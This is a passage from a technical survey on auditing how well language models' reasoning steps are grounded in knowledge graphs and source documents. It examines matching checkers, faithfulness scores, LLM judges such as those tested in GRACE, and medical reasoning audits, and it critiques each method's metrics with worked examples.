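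Detours like this can even raise a score. If chain B in the example above also included a valid link to a neighbouring entity and another back, its ratio would rise from 67% to 80%, and the pooled ratio for the four chains from 70% to 75%. An auditor can limit the effect by counting each triple once per chain and flagging paths that revisit an entity.

The format of the steps determines whether their order affects the ratio. If each step is a relation and an entity, the lookup starts from the preceding entity, so a shuffled path will usually fail. If the model writes complete triples, shuffling them does not change the ratio, so the auditor has to test separately whether each triple connects to the next.

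To measure relevance, an auditor can compare the steps with a path known to be correct. Sui and colleagues do this for the retrieval part of FiDeLiS with a coverage ratio, the share of the correct path's steps that the method retrieves. On CWQ, it fell from 73% at depth one to 63% at depths above three. Coverage requires a reference path for every question, and it penalises a model that finds another good route. For example, if the reference path reaches Alice's child through her husband, a model that uses a direct link from Alice to the child has a validity ratio of 100% and a coverage of zero.

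## Checking free-text reasoning against a knowledge graph

RoG writes its plans using the graph's relation names, so a program can look them up directly. Most models reason in ordinary sentences, and a checker has to match each sentence to a triple before it can look anything up. Nguyen and colleagues built such a checker and used it to audit six models from 2023. The models' scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the matching problem is the same for any model that reasons in free text.

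### Matching a sentence to a triple

The checker works as follows:

1. A prompt shows the model five solved questions. Each solution is a numbered list of steps that ends with "So the answer is", and the model has to use the same format.
2. A program writes out every triple in the graph as a short text made of the head, the relation and the tail. Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors, gives each text an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
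3. The program embeds each step of the model's reasoning in the same way and retrieves the ten triples with the most similar embeddings.
4. It scores these ten triples and keeps the best one.
5. If the best score for any step is below 0.7, the chain has a factual error.
6. The program joins the triples in the order of the steps, then tests whether they connect and whether the answer is correct.

The score in the fourth stage is the average of three numbers:

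$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the similarity of the two embeddings, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ score from 0 to 1 how closely the head and tail names match some part of the step's text. Nguyen and colleagues added the name matches because similarity alone can favour a triple that leaves out an entity mentioned in the step.

The names therefore carry two thirds of the weight, and the relation affects the score only through the similarity. Three cases show the effect:

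| Case | Similarity | Head match | Tail match | Score | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Both names match, wrong relation | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Pass |
| One name has no match, all else perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | Fail |
| One name matches in part | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Pass |

In the first case, a similarity of only 0.1 is enough. The ten candidates are the most similar triples in the graph, so a value that low is probably rare. But a similarity this low doesn't guarantee that the sentence states the right relation. "Jeremy Bieber is the child of Justin Bieber" would pass because it contains both names from the triple (Justin Bieber, child_of, Jeremy Bieber), even though it reverses the relationship. "Justin Bieber is not the child of Jeremy Bieber" would also pass.

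In an example published by Nguyen and colleagues, the checker matched a reasoning step to a triple with the wrong relation. The question was where the main artist of a Rihanna concert tour grew up, and the model wrote that Rihanna "was raised in Barbados". The checker matched this to a triple that gives her nationality as Barbados, and Nguyen and colleagues list the reasoning as correct, although a person's nationality doesn't establish where they grew up.

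The last row of the table uses the paper's example of a factual error, "Justin Bieber is the child of James Brown". Suppose the checker compares this sentence with the true triple about Jeremy Bieber. "Jeremy Bieber" overlaps with "Justin Bieber" in the sentence, which gives a tail match of about 0.62. The step then needs a similarity of 0.49 to pass, which is plausible for two texts with the same subject and relation. The next step, that James Brown is the father of Teddy Brown, would probably still fail.

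The program may not have applied the rule this way. The paper's text describes comparing the average with the threshold, but the pseudocode in its appendix compares the plain similarity, $\tau$. The pseudocode version would reject more wrong relations, but also more true sentences whose wording differs from the graph's, since a relation such as location.country.administrative_divisions does not read like ordinary English.

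Testing the relation separately would be safer. *Call Me When Necessary* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this in Readi, a method for answering questions from graphs and tables. A model writes a path of relations in its own words, such as "border" starting from France. For each relation, a program retrieves the five most similar relation names in the graph and, starting from the known entity, checks whether any of them can be followed. In this example, it replaces "border" with "adjoin". In the paper's tests, 46% to 60% of the models' initial paths could be followed through the graph. The match is still approximate, because the candidates for "border" also include "near_by", but entity names can no longer compensate for a poor match on the relation.

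### Testing the whole chain

After matching each step to a triple, the checker looks for three kinds of error. A factual error means at least one step has no triple with a high enough score. A coherence error means a triple does not begin at the entity where the previous one ended. An answer error means the path is sound but the answer is wrong. The checker records a coherence error only if there is no factual error, so the published counts understate how often chains are incoherent.

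A chain can fail to support its answer even when every step is grounded. In one example, the model was asked for the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado. It wrote that the cruzado was the currency of Brazil from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil is the country where the cruzado was used, and answered "Brazilian real". The answer is correct and both steps are true, but they match the same triple, and no step connects Brazil to the real.

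The coherence test also conflicts with the prompt. Two of the five solved examples would fail it:

- In one, both steps start from Bolivia. The first places it in South America and the second lists its neighbours.
- In the other, both steps start from the music group Mary Mary and each names one member.

A model could lose marks for imitating these examples. The group has two members, which are most naturally listed as two separate facts, and these facts do not form a path.

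A chain can also pass the check after dealing with only part of a question, because many questions set more than one condition. The Bolivia question asks for a neighbouring country with an army above a certain size, and the example's answer is "Brazil", with no mention of the army. A single path from Bolivia to Brazil shows only that the two countries share a border. According to Cheng and colleagues, 55% of the questions in CWQ combine several conditions of this kind.

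The published pseudocode cannot have produced the reported results, which include incoherent chains and large edit distances (a second measure, described below). It moves on to the next triple before the coherence check, so it would never report a coherence error. It also starts its search for the minimum edit distance at zero, so it would always return zero. Nguyen and colleagues released their code, which is a better basis for repeating the audit.

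### The faithfulness score

Some models decline to answer or ignore the required format, so Nguyen and colleagues sort responses into four groups: faithful reasoning ($FR$), unfaithful reasoning ($UR$), abstentions ($A$) and unstructured responses ($U$). The faithfulness score is the F1 of precision ($P$) and recall ($R$):

$$P = \frac{FR}{FR + UR} \qquad R = \frac{FR}{FR + UR + A + U}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{FR}{FR + UR + \frac{1}{2}(A + U)}$$

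The last form shows that an abstention or an unstructured response counts as half a failure. In the four-chain example from the previous section, suppose chain A reaches the correct answer. Then one chain is faithful, two are unfaithful and one is unstructured. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 2/7, or 29%, compared with a pooled validity ratio of 70%.

Recall is easier to interpret than F1 because it is the share of all responses that are faithful. The difference between the two matters most for models that often abstain. The published scores imply that about 26% of Qwen-7B's responses on CWQ were abstentions or unstructured, compared with about 7% of ChatGPT's. Abstentions are hard to count accurately because the program looks for words such as "cannot", "unknown" and "unclear", which can also appear in a response that answers the question.

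The edit distance gives partial credit by counting the fewest additions and removals of steps needed to turn the model's path into a reference path, taken from the query that came with the question. If the reference has two steps and the model gets one right and one wrong, the distance is 2, because the wrong step must be removed and the missing one added. The reported distances are much larger, for example 57.94 for ChatGPT on CWQ, although the paths have only a few steps. They are presumably percentages, but the paper does not explain the scaling. Like the coverage ratio, this measure penalises a model that takes a different valid route.

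### Results for six models from 2023

The audit used 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another benchmark of questions about Freebase. All of them need at least two links. The table gives the F1 scores for the answer and the reasoning, with the gap in percentage points:

| Model | CWQ answer | CWQ reasoning | CWQ gap | GrailQA answer | GrailQA reasoning | GrailQA gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
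| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

The average gap is 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. Without Vicuna, the CWQ average would be 13.2.

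If a chain must reach the correct answer to count as faithful, the gap consists of correct answers whose reasoning failed the check. Going by recall, this was true of about a quarter of ChatGPT's correct answers on CWQ and 82% on GrailQA. But Nguyen and colleagues list the Rihanna case as correct reasoning with an incorrect answer, which their own definition rules out. If the scores include such cases, the gap understates how many correct answers had reasoning that failed the check.

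Factual errors were the most common type of error on both benchmarks, and incoherent paths made up a larger share of errors on GrailQA than on CWQ. A step was labeled a factual error if no triple scored high enough, so even a true statement could get the label. In one case, the model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The closest triple, which gives her place of death as Easton, scored 0.57, so the step failed even though Easton is in Connecticut.

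ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ rose slightly, from 37.13 to 38.60, when the solved examples also included a relation path as a plan. With four sampled responses it rose to 40.73, but the researchers report the best performance among the four, so some of this gain comes from having more attempts.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between answers and reasoning widens as models get larger, and suggest that larger models may know the answer without needing to reason. On GrailQA, the gap rises fairly steadily, from 11.72 and 14.23 for the two smallest models to 19.52 for ChatGPT. On CWQ, however, ChatGPT has the second-smallest gap, and Vicuna, a mid-sized model, has the largest.

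The trend on GrailQA is also weaker evidence than it looks. All the reasoning scores are below 5, so the gap nearly equals the answer score and grows mostly because larger models answered more questions correctly. ChatGPT, however, has the highest ratio of reasoning score to answer score on both benchmarks, 0.74 on CWQ and 0.18 on GrailQA, so its correct answers were the most likely to come with a chain that passed.

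Six models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training, and the paper's figure of 175 billion parameters for ChatGPT is an estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. The gap on CWQ was almost the same for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as for the 7-billion-parameter one, while the gap on GrailQA was 5 points larger.

### How well the checker agrees with people

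To test the checker, two doctoral students labelled 100 of ChatGPT's responses on CWQ. When the checker classified a chain as faithful, the students agreed 95% of the time. But it passed 84% of the chains they considered faithful and wrongly failed the rest. For unfaithful chains, precision was 86% and recall was 96%.

The checker was therefore too strict overall. It marked 35.9% of ChatGPT's chains on CWQ as faithful, and correcting for both kinds of error raises this to about 41% ($35.9 \times 0.954 / 0.839$). The correction narrows the gap between the share of faithful chains and the share of correct answers (48.2%) from about 12 points to about 7. This is a rough estimate based on only 100 responses, but it suggests that a good part of the gap came from the checker's errors.

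The students also judged the chains against the reference paths, marking a chain as incorrect if a step used an entity or relation that was not in those paths. The test therefore measures how well the program reproduces the students' comparison with the reference paths. A true chain that took another route could fail both the program's check and the students'.

### Why the GrailQA scores are so low

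ChatGPT's recall on GrailQA corresponds to 69 faithful chains out of 1,813, or 3.8%. A model seems unlikely to be ten times worse at grounded reasoning on one set of Freebase questions than on another.

Longer questions explain little of the difference. About 16% of the GrailQA questions need three or more links, compared with 2.5% of the CWQ questions in this audit. Even if all 69 faithful chains came from the 1,528 two-link questions, only 4.5% of those questions would have one.

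The quality of the benchmark is another possible cause. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 16 benchmarks by hand for wrong or outdated answers and unclear questions. They judged 30% of 60 GrailQA examples and 49% of 300 CWQ examples to be correct. Two caveats are that they were also introducing their own benchmark and that the GrailQA sample leaves a margin of error of about 12 points. A poor answer key would help explain the low answer scores on GrailQA, but not why 82% of the answers that matched the key had failing chains.

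That is more likely to involve the graph or the matching. Freebase has about 126 million triples, but to save space, Nguyen and colleagues searched only the small parts that the benchmark's own queries return. A true step would have no triple to match if it relied on a fact outside those parts. The answer test was also much more lenient than the test of the chain, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it.

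The structure of Freebase may cause further failures. Cheng and colleagues explain that it stores some facts through compound nodes, which have no name. For example, the border between France and Germany takes two triples, one from France to a compound node and another from that node to Germany. If the audit's graph kept these nodes, each triple would lack one of the country names, so the sentence "France borders Germany" could score at most 0.67, just below the threshold.

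These problems could also affect CWQ, and nobody has measured whether they are worse on GrailQA. The human test covered only CWQ, so the checker's error on GrailQA is unknown. The GrailQA scores are therefore not good evidence that only 4% of ChatGPT's chains were grounded.

### Can models recognise a valid path?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell a valid path from an invalid one. They gave each model a question from CWQ, the correct answer and a path, and asked whether the path led to the answer. The invalid paths had random entities swapped in, had their triples shuffled, or belonged to a different question. Without solved examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 75% to 93%, and the researchers conclude that the models have enough knowledge to reason well.

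However, the accuracy is the average over four types of path, three of which are invalid, so a model that rejected every path would score 75%. LLaMA2 scored 78% by rejecting almost everything, and it accepted only 19% of the valid paths. Qwen-7B scored 75% but was much more useful, accepting 95% of the valid paths and rejecting about 68% of the invalid ones. ChatGPT did well on both, accepting 70% of the valid paths and rejecting 93% to nearly 100% of each invalid type.

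ChatGPT had particular trouble with shuffled paths when the prompt included solved examples with written reasoning. It rejected only 59% of them, compared with 96% of the paths with swapped entities. A shuffled path still contains all the facts needed for the answer, so accepting one is a less serious mistake than accepting a false fact. However, the result suggests that a language model may be a poor judge of whether steps connect. A program can test this exactly if it has the triples.

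### Similar checks on newer models

No one appears to have repeated this audit on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is SAFE, in which Kwon and colleagues have the model write each step as a single triple. A separate verifier model, fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, then checks the triple against passages supplied with the question. The verifier replaces the similarity score and labels wrong relations and missing entities separately. Kwon and colleagues used it to improve answers during reasoning rather than to audit unassisted chains. With the verifier, accuracy on 300 questions rose from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, two of the models tested.

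Another option is to extract facts from the reasoning chain but check them without a graph. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used a model to list the self-contained facts in a chain, leaving out plans and interpretations of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each fact with a web search. This avoids matching sentences to triples and covers far more facts than Freebase does. The researchers checked 20 labels by hand and found them all accurate, though a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

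Free text is easiest to check when the source contains everything that is true. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checks reasoning chains on artificial logic puzzles, which meet this condition. A parser extracted every assertion of the form "[entity] is [attribute]", skipping sentences with words like "suppose", and a theorem prover tested whether each assertion followed from the puzzle. Of about 89,000 assertions in 1,768 chains with correct answers, 94.6% followed. Unlike a lookup in Freebase, the prover can also confirm deductions. The 94.6% is a share of steps, so it is not comparable with the chain-level scores of Nguyen and colleagues. If errors were independent, at about 50 assertions per chain, only 6% of the chains would be free of false assertions.

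## Checking reasoning steps against documents

People are too slow to check thousands of chains against documents, so most audits use a judge, a language model that compares each step with the source. The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt can change the results considerably. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Pham and colleagues' GRACE benchmark, in which people labeled every step.

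### What a judge reads and decides

In GRACE, the judge's prompt contains the passages, the question, the whole reasoning chain and a list of error types with definitions. For each step, the judge writes two to four sentences comparing the step's claims with the passages. It then labels the step faithful (grounded) or unfaithful and, if unfaithful, picks an error type.

With only two labels, a judge has to decide borderline cases one way or the other. In the chain about Majstorović, a lenient judge could take the description of Hammarby IF as Brommapojkarna's "Stockholm rival" as evidence that both clubs are in Stockholm, while a strict one could object that it only locates Hammarby. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, label documents as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant. They added the middle label because, with only two, systems refused to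 answer whenever no single document settled the question. They count a claim in the final answer as grounded if the answer cites a fully or partially supporting document and at least two of three judges agree that this document backs the claim. An auditor of reasoning steps also needs a rule for counting partial support. If a source fully supports six of ten steps and partially supports two more, the share of grounded steps is 80% if partial support counts and 60% if it doesn't.

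The judge also needs a standard for inferences. Pham and colleagues require each inference to follow deductively from the passages. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser test that accepts an inference if it is clinically defensible given the evidence so far, because doctors often reason from symptoms to the most probable explanation. Fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis but do not prove it, so "this may well be meningitis" could pass the looser test, while "this is meningitis" should fail both.

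Some judges see only one step at a time. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, the judge receives the question, the answer options, the correct answer and a single step, which it labels correct, error or uncertain. This prevents the rest of the chain from influencing the label, but a step such as "it is therefore the better treatment" means little without the steps before it. The judge also receives no document, so it checks each step against its own medical knowledge. Its labels are estimates of factual accuracy and don't show whether a step is grounded in a source.

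That audit leaves uncertain steps out of its error rate. Suppose the judge labels 70 steps correct, 10 wrong and 20 uncertain. The reported rate is 12.5% (10 of 80), but even if those 80 labels are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The number of uncertain steps should therefore appear next to the rate.

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole response can miss a gap between reasonable steps and an unsupported conclusion. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a response about a patient with a varicocele, a swelling of veins in the scrotum. The response recommended reassurance and no further imaging, but a physician wanted tests of urination and follow-up imaging. In an audit that traced the support for each step, the varicocele counted as relevant, but the recommendations failed because they rested on poorly supported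 premises. Although this is a single case and the audit traced support within the response rather than in an outside source, it is a reason to have the judge name the evidence for each step.

### How GRACE was built

Pham and colleagues drew 15,706 questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA contain multi-hop questions about sets of Wikipedia passages, some of which are included as distractors. ReClor contains logic questions from American admissions tests, and LogiQA contains similar questions from Chinese civil service exams. Each logic question comes with one short passage.

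Ten models answered the questions, with instructions to rely only on the passages and cite them. Eight were open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The ten models together wrote about 160,000 chains with more than 640,000 steps.

Three judges, a Gemma 4 model and two Qwen3.5 models, then labelled every step. For 79.2% of steps, all three agreed on whether the step was faithful. The training set consists of 6,915 chains with high agreement, and all of its labels come from the judges.

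To get hard cases for the test set, the researchers ranked chains by how much the judges disagreed and chose from the most disputed, while keeping a balance between the ten models. Two pairs of annotators each labelled a different half of these chains. Both people in a pair labelled every step independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. The final test set has 437 chains with 2,044 steps.

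GRACE's annotators agreed on whether a step was faithful with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. REVEAL reported values below 0.5, even though the GRACE chains were chosen for difficulty. Training on a shared list of error types and working from a fixed set of passages probably helped. The annotators could also see the correct answer, which may have made them more forgiving of steps that led to it. A bias they all shared would not lower the kappa.

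### How well models judge steps

The table shows how closely various judges matched the human labels. The score is the F1 for classifying steps as faithful or unfaithful, averaged over the two Wikipedia datasets, the two logic datasets, and all four:

| Judge | Wikipedia datasets | Logic datasets | All four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
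| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 79.3 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.6 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 37.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 74.3 | 62.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 77.4 | 55.2 | 66.0 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro has the best overall score because it leads on the logic questions. But GPT-5.4 did better at checking claims against Wikipedia passages, which is closer to what most grounding audits require.

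For example, suppose 40 of 100 steps are ungrounded and a judge has 80% precision and recall. It flags 32 of the ungrounded steps, misses the other 8, and wrongly flags 8 grounded steps. Because it makes equal numbers of each error, its estimate of the overall rate is correct at 40%, but one in five of its flags is wrong. If a judge had the same F1 but unequal precision and recall, its estimate of the overall rate would also be wrong.

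Without fine-tuning, the two 8-billion-parameter models are of little use. If the F1 is for finding unfaithful steps, both scored lower than a judge that flagged every step, which would average about 55 over the four datasets. Fine-tuning on the GRACE training set raised both by more than 20 points. On the Wikipedia datasets, the fine-tuned models matched Gemma-4-31B, so a small judge can check a large number of document-based chains with less compute. The fine-tuned models remained much weaker on logic. The training and test questions come from the same four datasets, so a fine-tuned judge may do worse on other kinds of documents.

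Gemini-3.1-Pro's four-point lead over Gemma-4-31B could be smaller on ordinary chains, because the test set consists of chains on which three Gemma and Qwen judges disagreed. At least one of those three must have been wrong on every disputed step. The GPT and Gemini models had no part in the selection.

Pham and colleagues also tested the prompt without its list of error types, which lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. The list helped more on the logic datasets, where it raised scores by 9 to 10 points, than on the Wikipedia datasets, where it raised Gemma's score by about 7 points and Qwen's by fewer than 3. Some of the gain may come from matching the annotators' conventions, since they used the same list, but an auditor with a clear definition of an error would want the judge to follow it anyway.

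In another test, the judge labelled one step per prompt, with the passages and all the earlier steps in view. Gemma's average fell from 77.5 to 67.3, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 74.6 to 75.6. The fine-tuned models did slightly better when they labelled all the steps together. Later steps can clarify what an earlier one meant, but they can also make an unsupported claim look established. Judging the whole chain at once is the better default because it takes less compute. A typical chain for the Wikipedia questions has four steps and about 1,560 words of passages, which the judge would otherwise have to read four times. But Gemma's ten-point drop shows that the choice needs testing for each judge.

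### How many steps were unfaithful

In the GRACE test set, annotators marked 44.0% of steps as unfaithful on MuSiQue and 49.0% on 2WikiMHQA, which are both multi-hop datasets. The rates were lower on the logic datasets, at 29.4% for LogiQA and 30.8% for ReClor. Pham and colleagues suggest that multi-hop questions are harder because the model has to find and link facts in several passages, and can fail at each link.

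When the researchers first sorted errors into types, at least 98% of those on the logic datasets were errors of inference, such as treating "almost all" as "all", while at least 97% of those on the Wikipedia datasets involved mishandled evidence. The results on the logic datasets are therefore weak evidence of how often models state facts that their sources do not contain.

The differences between models were large:

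| Source of the chains | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B (lowest) | 16.1% |
| Three open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, average | 23.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 30.8% |
| Five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (highest) | 58.1% |

The average in the second row includes the first row. Each model contributed only about 200 steps, so sampling error alone is about seven percentage points for a single model, and more if errors cluster within chains. The gap between the larger and smaller open-weight models is too big to be chance, but the gap between Gemini-3-Flash and the larger open-weight models could be.

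These rates don't estimate how often models write ungrounded steps in ordinary use, because the chains were chosen for causing disagreement among judges. Judges rarely disagree about a step that plainly repeats a passage, so such steps are probably underrepresented. The training experiment in the same paper offers a rough comparison, since it does not appear to have selected chains this way. Before training, two judges rated about 78% of Qwen3-8B's steps as faithful, leaving about 22% unfaithful, half the average for models of similar size in the test set. The 22% figure rests on automatic labels, so it isn't a reliable estimate of prevalence either, but the comparison suggests that the test set considerably overstates the problem.

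Among test chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer (51.6% on the Wikipedia datasets and 47.3% on the logic datasets). In some cases, as with Majstorović's club, the model filled a gap with a true fact from memory. In others it corrected itself. One ReClor question gives the principle that knowingly selling a defective item as sound is fraud, followed by the claim that Wilton committed fraud when he sold a bicycle with bad brakes while "knowing very little about its condition". Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fitted the principle, then wrote in the next step that Wilton did not know about the brakes, and chose the right answer. Guessing also gives the right answer a quarter of the time on questions with four options.

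The 49.5% figure has the same selection problem as the other rates, and an unfaithful step in a disputed chain may be minor. But it still shows that filtering chains by their final answers would leave many ungrounded steps in place.

### Checking whether the required knowledge is there

A chain can be fully grounded and still leave out something the answer depends on. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, measure this by first listing the knowledge that a question requires. They built the lists for the 14,043 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects:

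1. Four models (GPT-4o, Llama3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4) each wrote short, self-contained statements that help to derive the correct answer.
2. A program grouped statements with similar meanings into clusters.
3. From each cluster it kept the statement closest to the centre.

This gave 112,780 statements, about eight per question. An evaluator model then reads a chain and labels each statement on the question's list as correctly applied, incorrectly applied or unused. If $c$, $w$ and $u$ are the numbers of statements with these labels, the two measures are

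$$\text{Knowledge precision} = \frac{c}{c + w} \qquad \text{Knowledge recall} = \frac{c}{c + w + u}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what a common nuclear fission reactor does, and the correct option is that it heats water. The list has seven statements. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 applied three of them correctly and none incorrectly, for 100% precision and 43% recall, and answered correctly. Llama3.1-8B applied all seven correctly, scoring 100% on both measures, but chose "generates electricity directly", which contradicts one of the statements.

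Across 13 models, precision ranged from 86.3% to 98.0% and recall from 67.3% to 91.7%. Precision was at least 98.1% for every model on correct answers and between 60.9% and 88.2% on wrong ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that models often fail because they do not recall relevant knowledge or do not apply it precisely.

However, the precision scores do not measure the share of steps that are grounded. The evaluator labels only the statements on the list, so an invented claim about something else would not lower the score. The lists also consist of knowledge that leads to the correct answer, so a chain that reaches that answer is likely to match them. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the evaluation covered only the explanation after the long thinking section, so it missed any false claims in the thinking section itself.

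Recall has the same weakness as the coverage ratio for graphs, because it penalises a model that reaches the answer in fewer steps. The distilled model in the reactor example needed only three statements. An overall recall of 90% may therefore be no better than one of 80%, unless every statement on the list is necessary.

Language models generated the source used in this method. To check it, the researchers had GPT-4o verify about 4,000 statements with web searches, and it accepted 94.1% of them. They reviewed 100 of the rejected statements by hand and found that only a third were false, which suggests that about 2% of all the statements were false. This check could miss false statements that GPT-4o accepted.

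One of the paper's examples contains such an error. The question is about water draining from a cone, and one of the nine listed statements gives the derivative of the volume with respect to height as $(\pi/3)r^2$. That would be right if the water's radius stayed constant, but the radius shrinks with the height, so the derivative is $\pi r^2$. Correct reasoning would therefore contradict the list, and a model that used the listed formula would get a rate three times too large, which matches none of the answer options.

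The lists were more useful for diagnosing why a model failed. Llama3-8B answered some questions wrongly after misapplying knowledge. When it was given the misapplied and unused statements, it answered 66.2% of those questions correctly on a second attempt. Part of the gain may come from statements that nearly give the answer away, such as the one about reactors not generating electricity directly.

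### Audits of medical reasoning

Medicine has the most step-level audits outside general knowledge. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), GPT-4o splits a response into steps, extracts the medical knowledge in each and turns it into a search query. It then retrieves material from medical textbooks and checks whether the step is consistent with that material. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that are consistent.

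The audit covered versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, both based on Qwen2.5. After medical training, their average index over five benchmarks ranged from 54.3% to 64.2%. The index can be higher on a benchmark where accuracy is lower. The best model answered 64.0% of MedMCQA questions correctly, with an index of 59.2%. On the much harder MedXpertQA, it answered 17.8% correctly, with an index of 65.9%. Most of its individual facts there agreed with the textbooks, so the wrong answers must often have come from missing knowledge or poor inferences.

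Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, found far fewer errors. They tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on 1,453 patient cases from published reports. An automated evaluator set aside repetitive steps and checked the rest against medical sources online. When the task was to recommend examinations, most models scored close to 95% for factuality, and the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, reached 98.75%.

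The gap between about 60% and about 95% probably has several causes. The models in the second audit were mostly larger, and the web contains support for more claims than a set of textbooks does. The two audits also used different questions, and only the second excluded repetitive steps. Nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the models without running both checks on the same chains. Quoting either number as the grounding rate for medical reasoning could mislead readers.

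Qiu and colleagues also measured completeness, the share of the reasoning steps in the original case report that the model's response included. Models often left out important steps even when the steps they wrote were accurate. A response with a high factuality score can therefore still give a poor argument for a diagnosis.

### Reasoning without the document in view

The audits above either give the model its source or search for evidence afterwards. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) instead trained small open models on the source documents and had them answer questions from memory. The documents were the articles and stories in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. GPT-4.1-mini extracted facts from the models' reasoning and compared them with the original text. Atmakuru and Goyal also tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge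 questions, with web pages as the source.

Depending on the model, 44% to 55% of the reasoning sentences on QuALITY contained a false fact, compared with 27% to 46% on TriviaQA. These figures include claims that the model later retracted. The rates are high partly because the six models are small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and partly because they had to recall details of particular stories. When reasoning needs to be grounded in a known document, the QuALITY result is a good argument for putting that document in the prompt instead of relying on training to teach it.

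### Newer models: what the response covers

No published audit of models released in the second half of 2026 appears to check each written reasoning step against documents. The closest recent work lists what a good response should contain and counts how much of it the response includes. This measures recall, so it can show that evidence is missing but not how many of the model's claims lack support.

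In science, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-MMR*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 235 questions about research papers. Experts linked each conclusion to the observations and intermediate claims that support it, mostly in figures. The table gives the average results when the models worked directly from the figures:

| Difficulty | Correct answers | Evidence covered | Intermediate claims covered |
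|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 86.9% | 63.9% | 48.1% |
| Medium | 49.7% | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| Hard | 10.6% | 43.4% | 33.3% |

On easy questions, models usually reached the right conclusion without stating all the evidence for it. On hard questions, they stated over 40% of the evidence but were rarely right. Giving them the experts' evidence statements raised average accuracy over all questions from 46.1% to 73.5%, so finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it. The scores cover only the final response, so they miss any evidence a model noted in its reasoning but didn't repeat.

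The available work in law is smaller and also concerns required steps. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examines cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where part of the analysis is deciding whether an interference with a right was lawful. In one setting, human annotators found this step in about 90% of the responses, while model judges found it in about 82%. The model judges were stricter than people even on whether a step was present, which is a simpler question than whether a source supports it.

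*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Physicians wrote criteria for each response and linked every medical claim in the criteria to a specific span of a source text. A reader can therefore trace why a response gained or lost a point, which is harder when a judge relies on its own knowledge.

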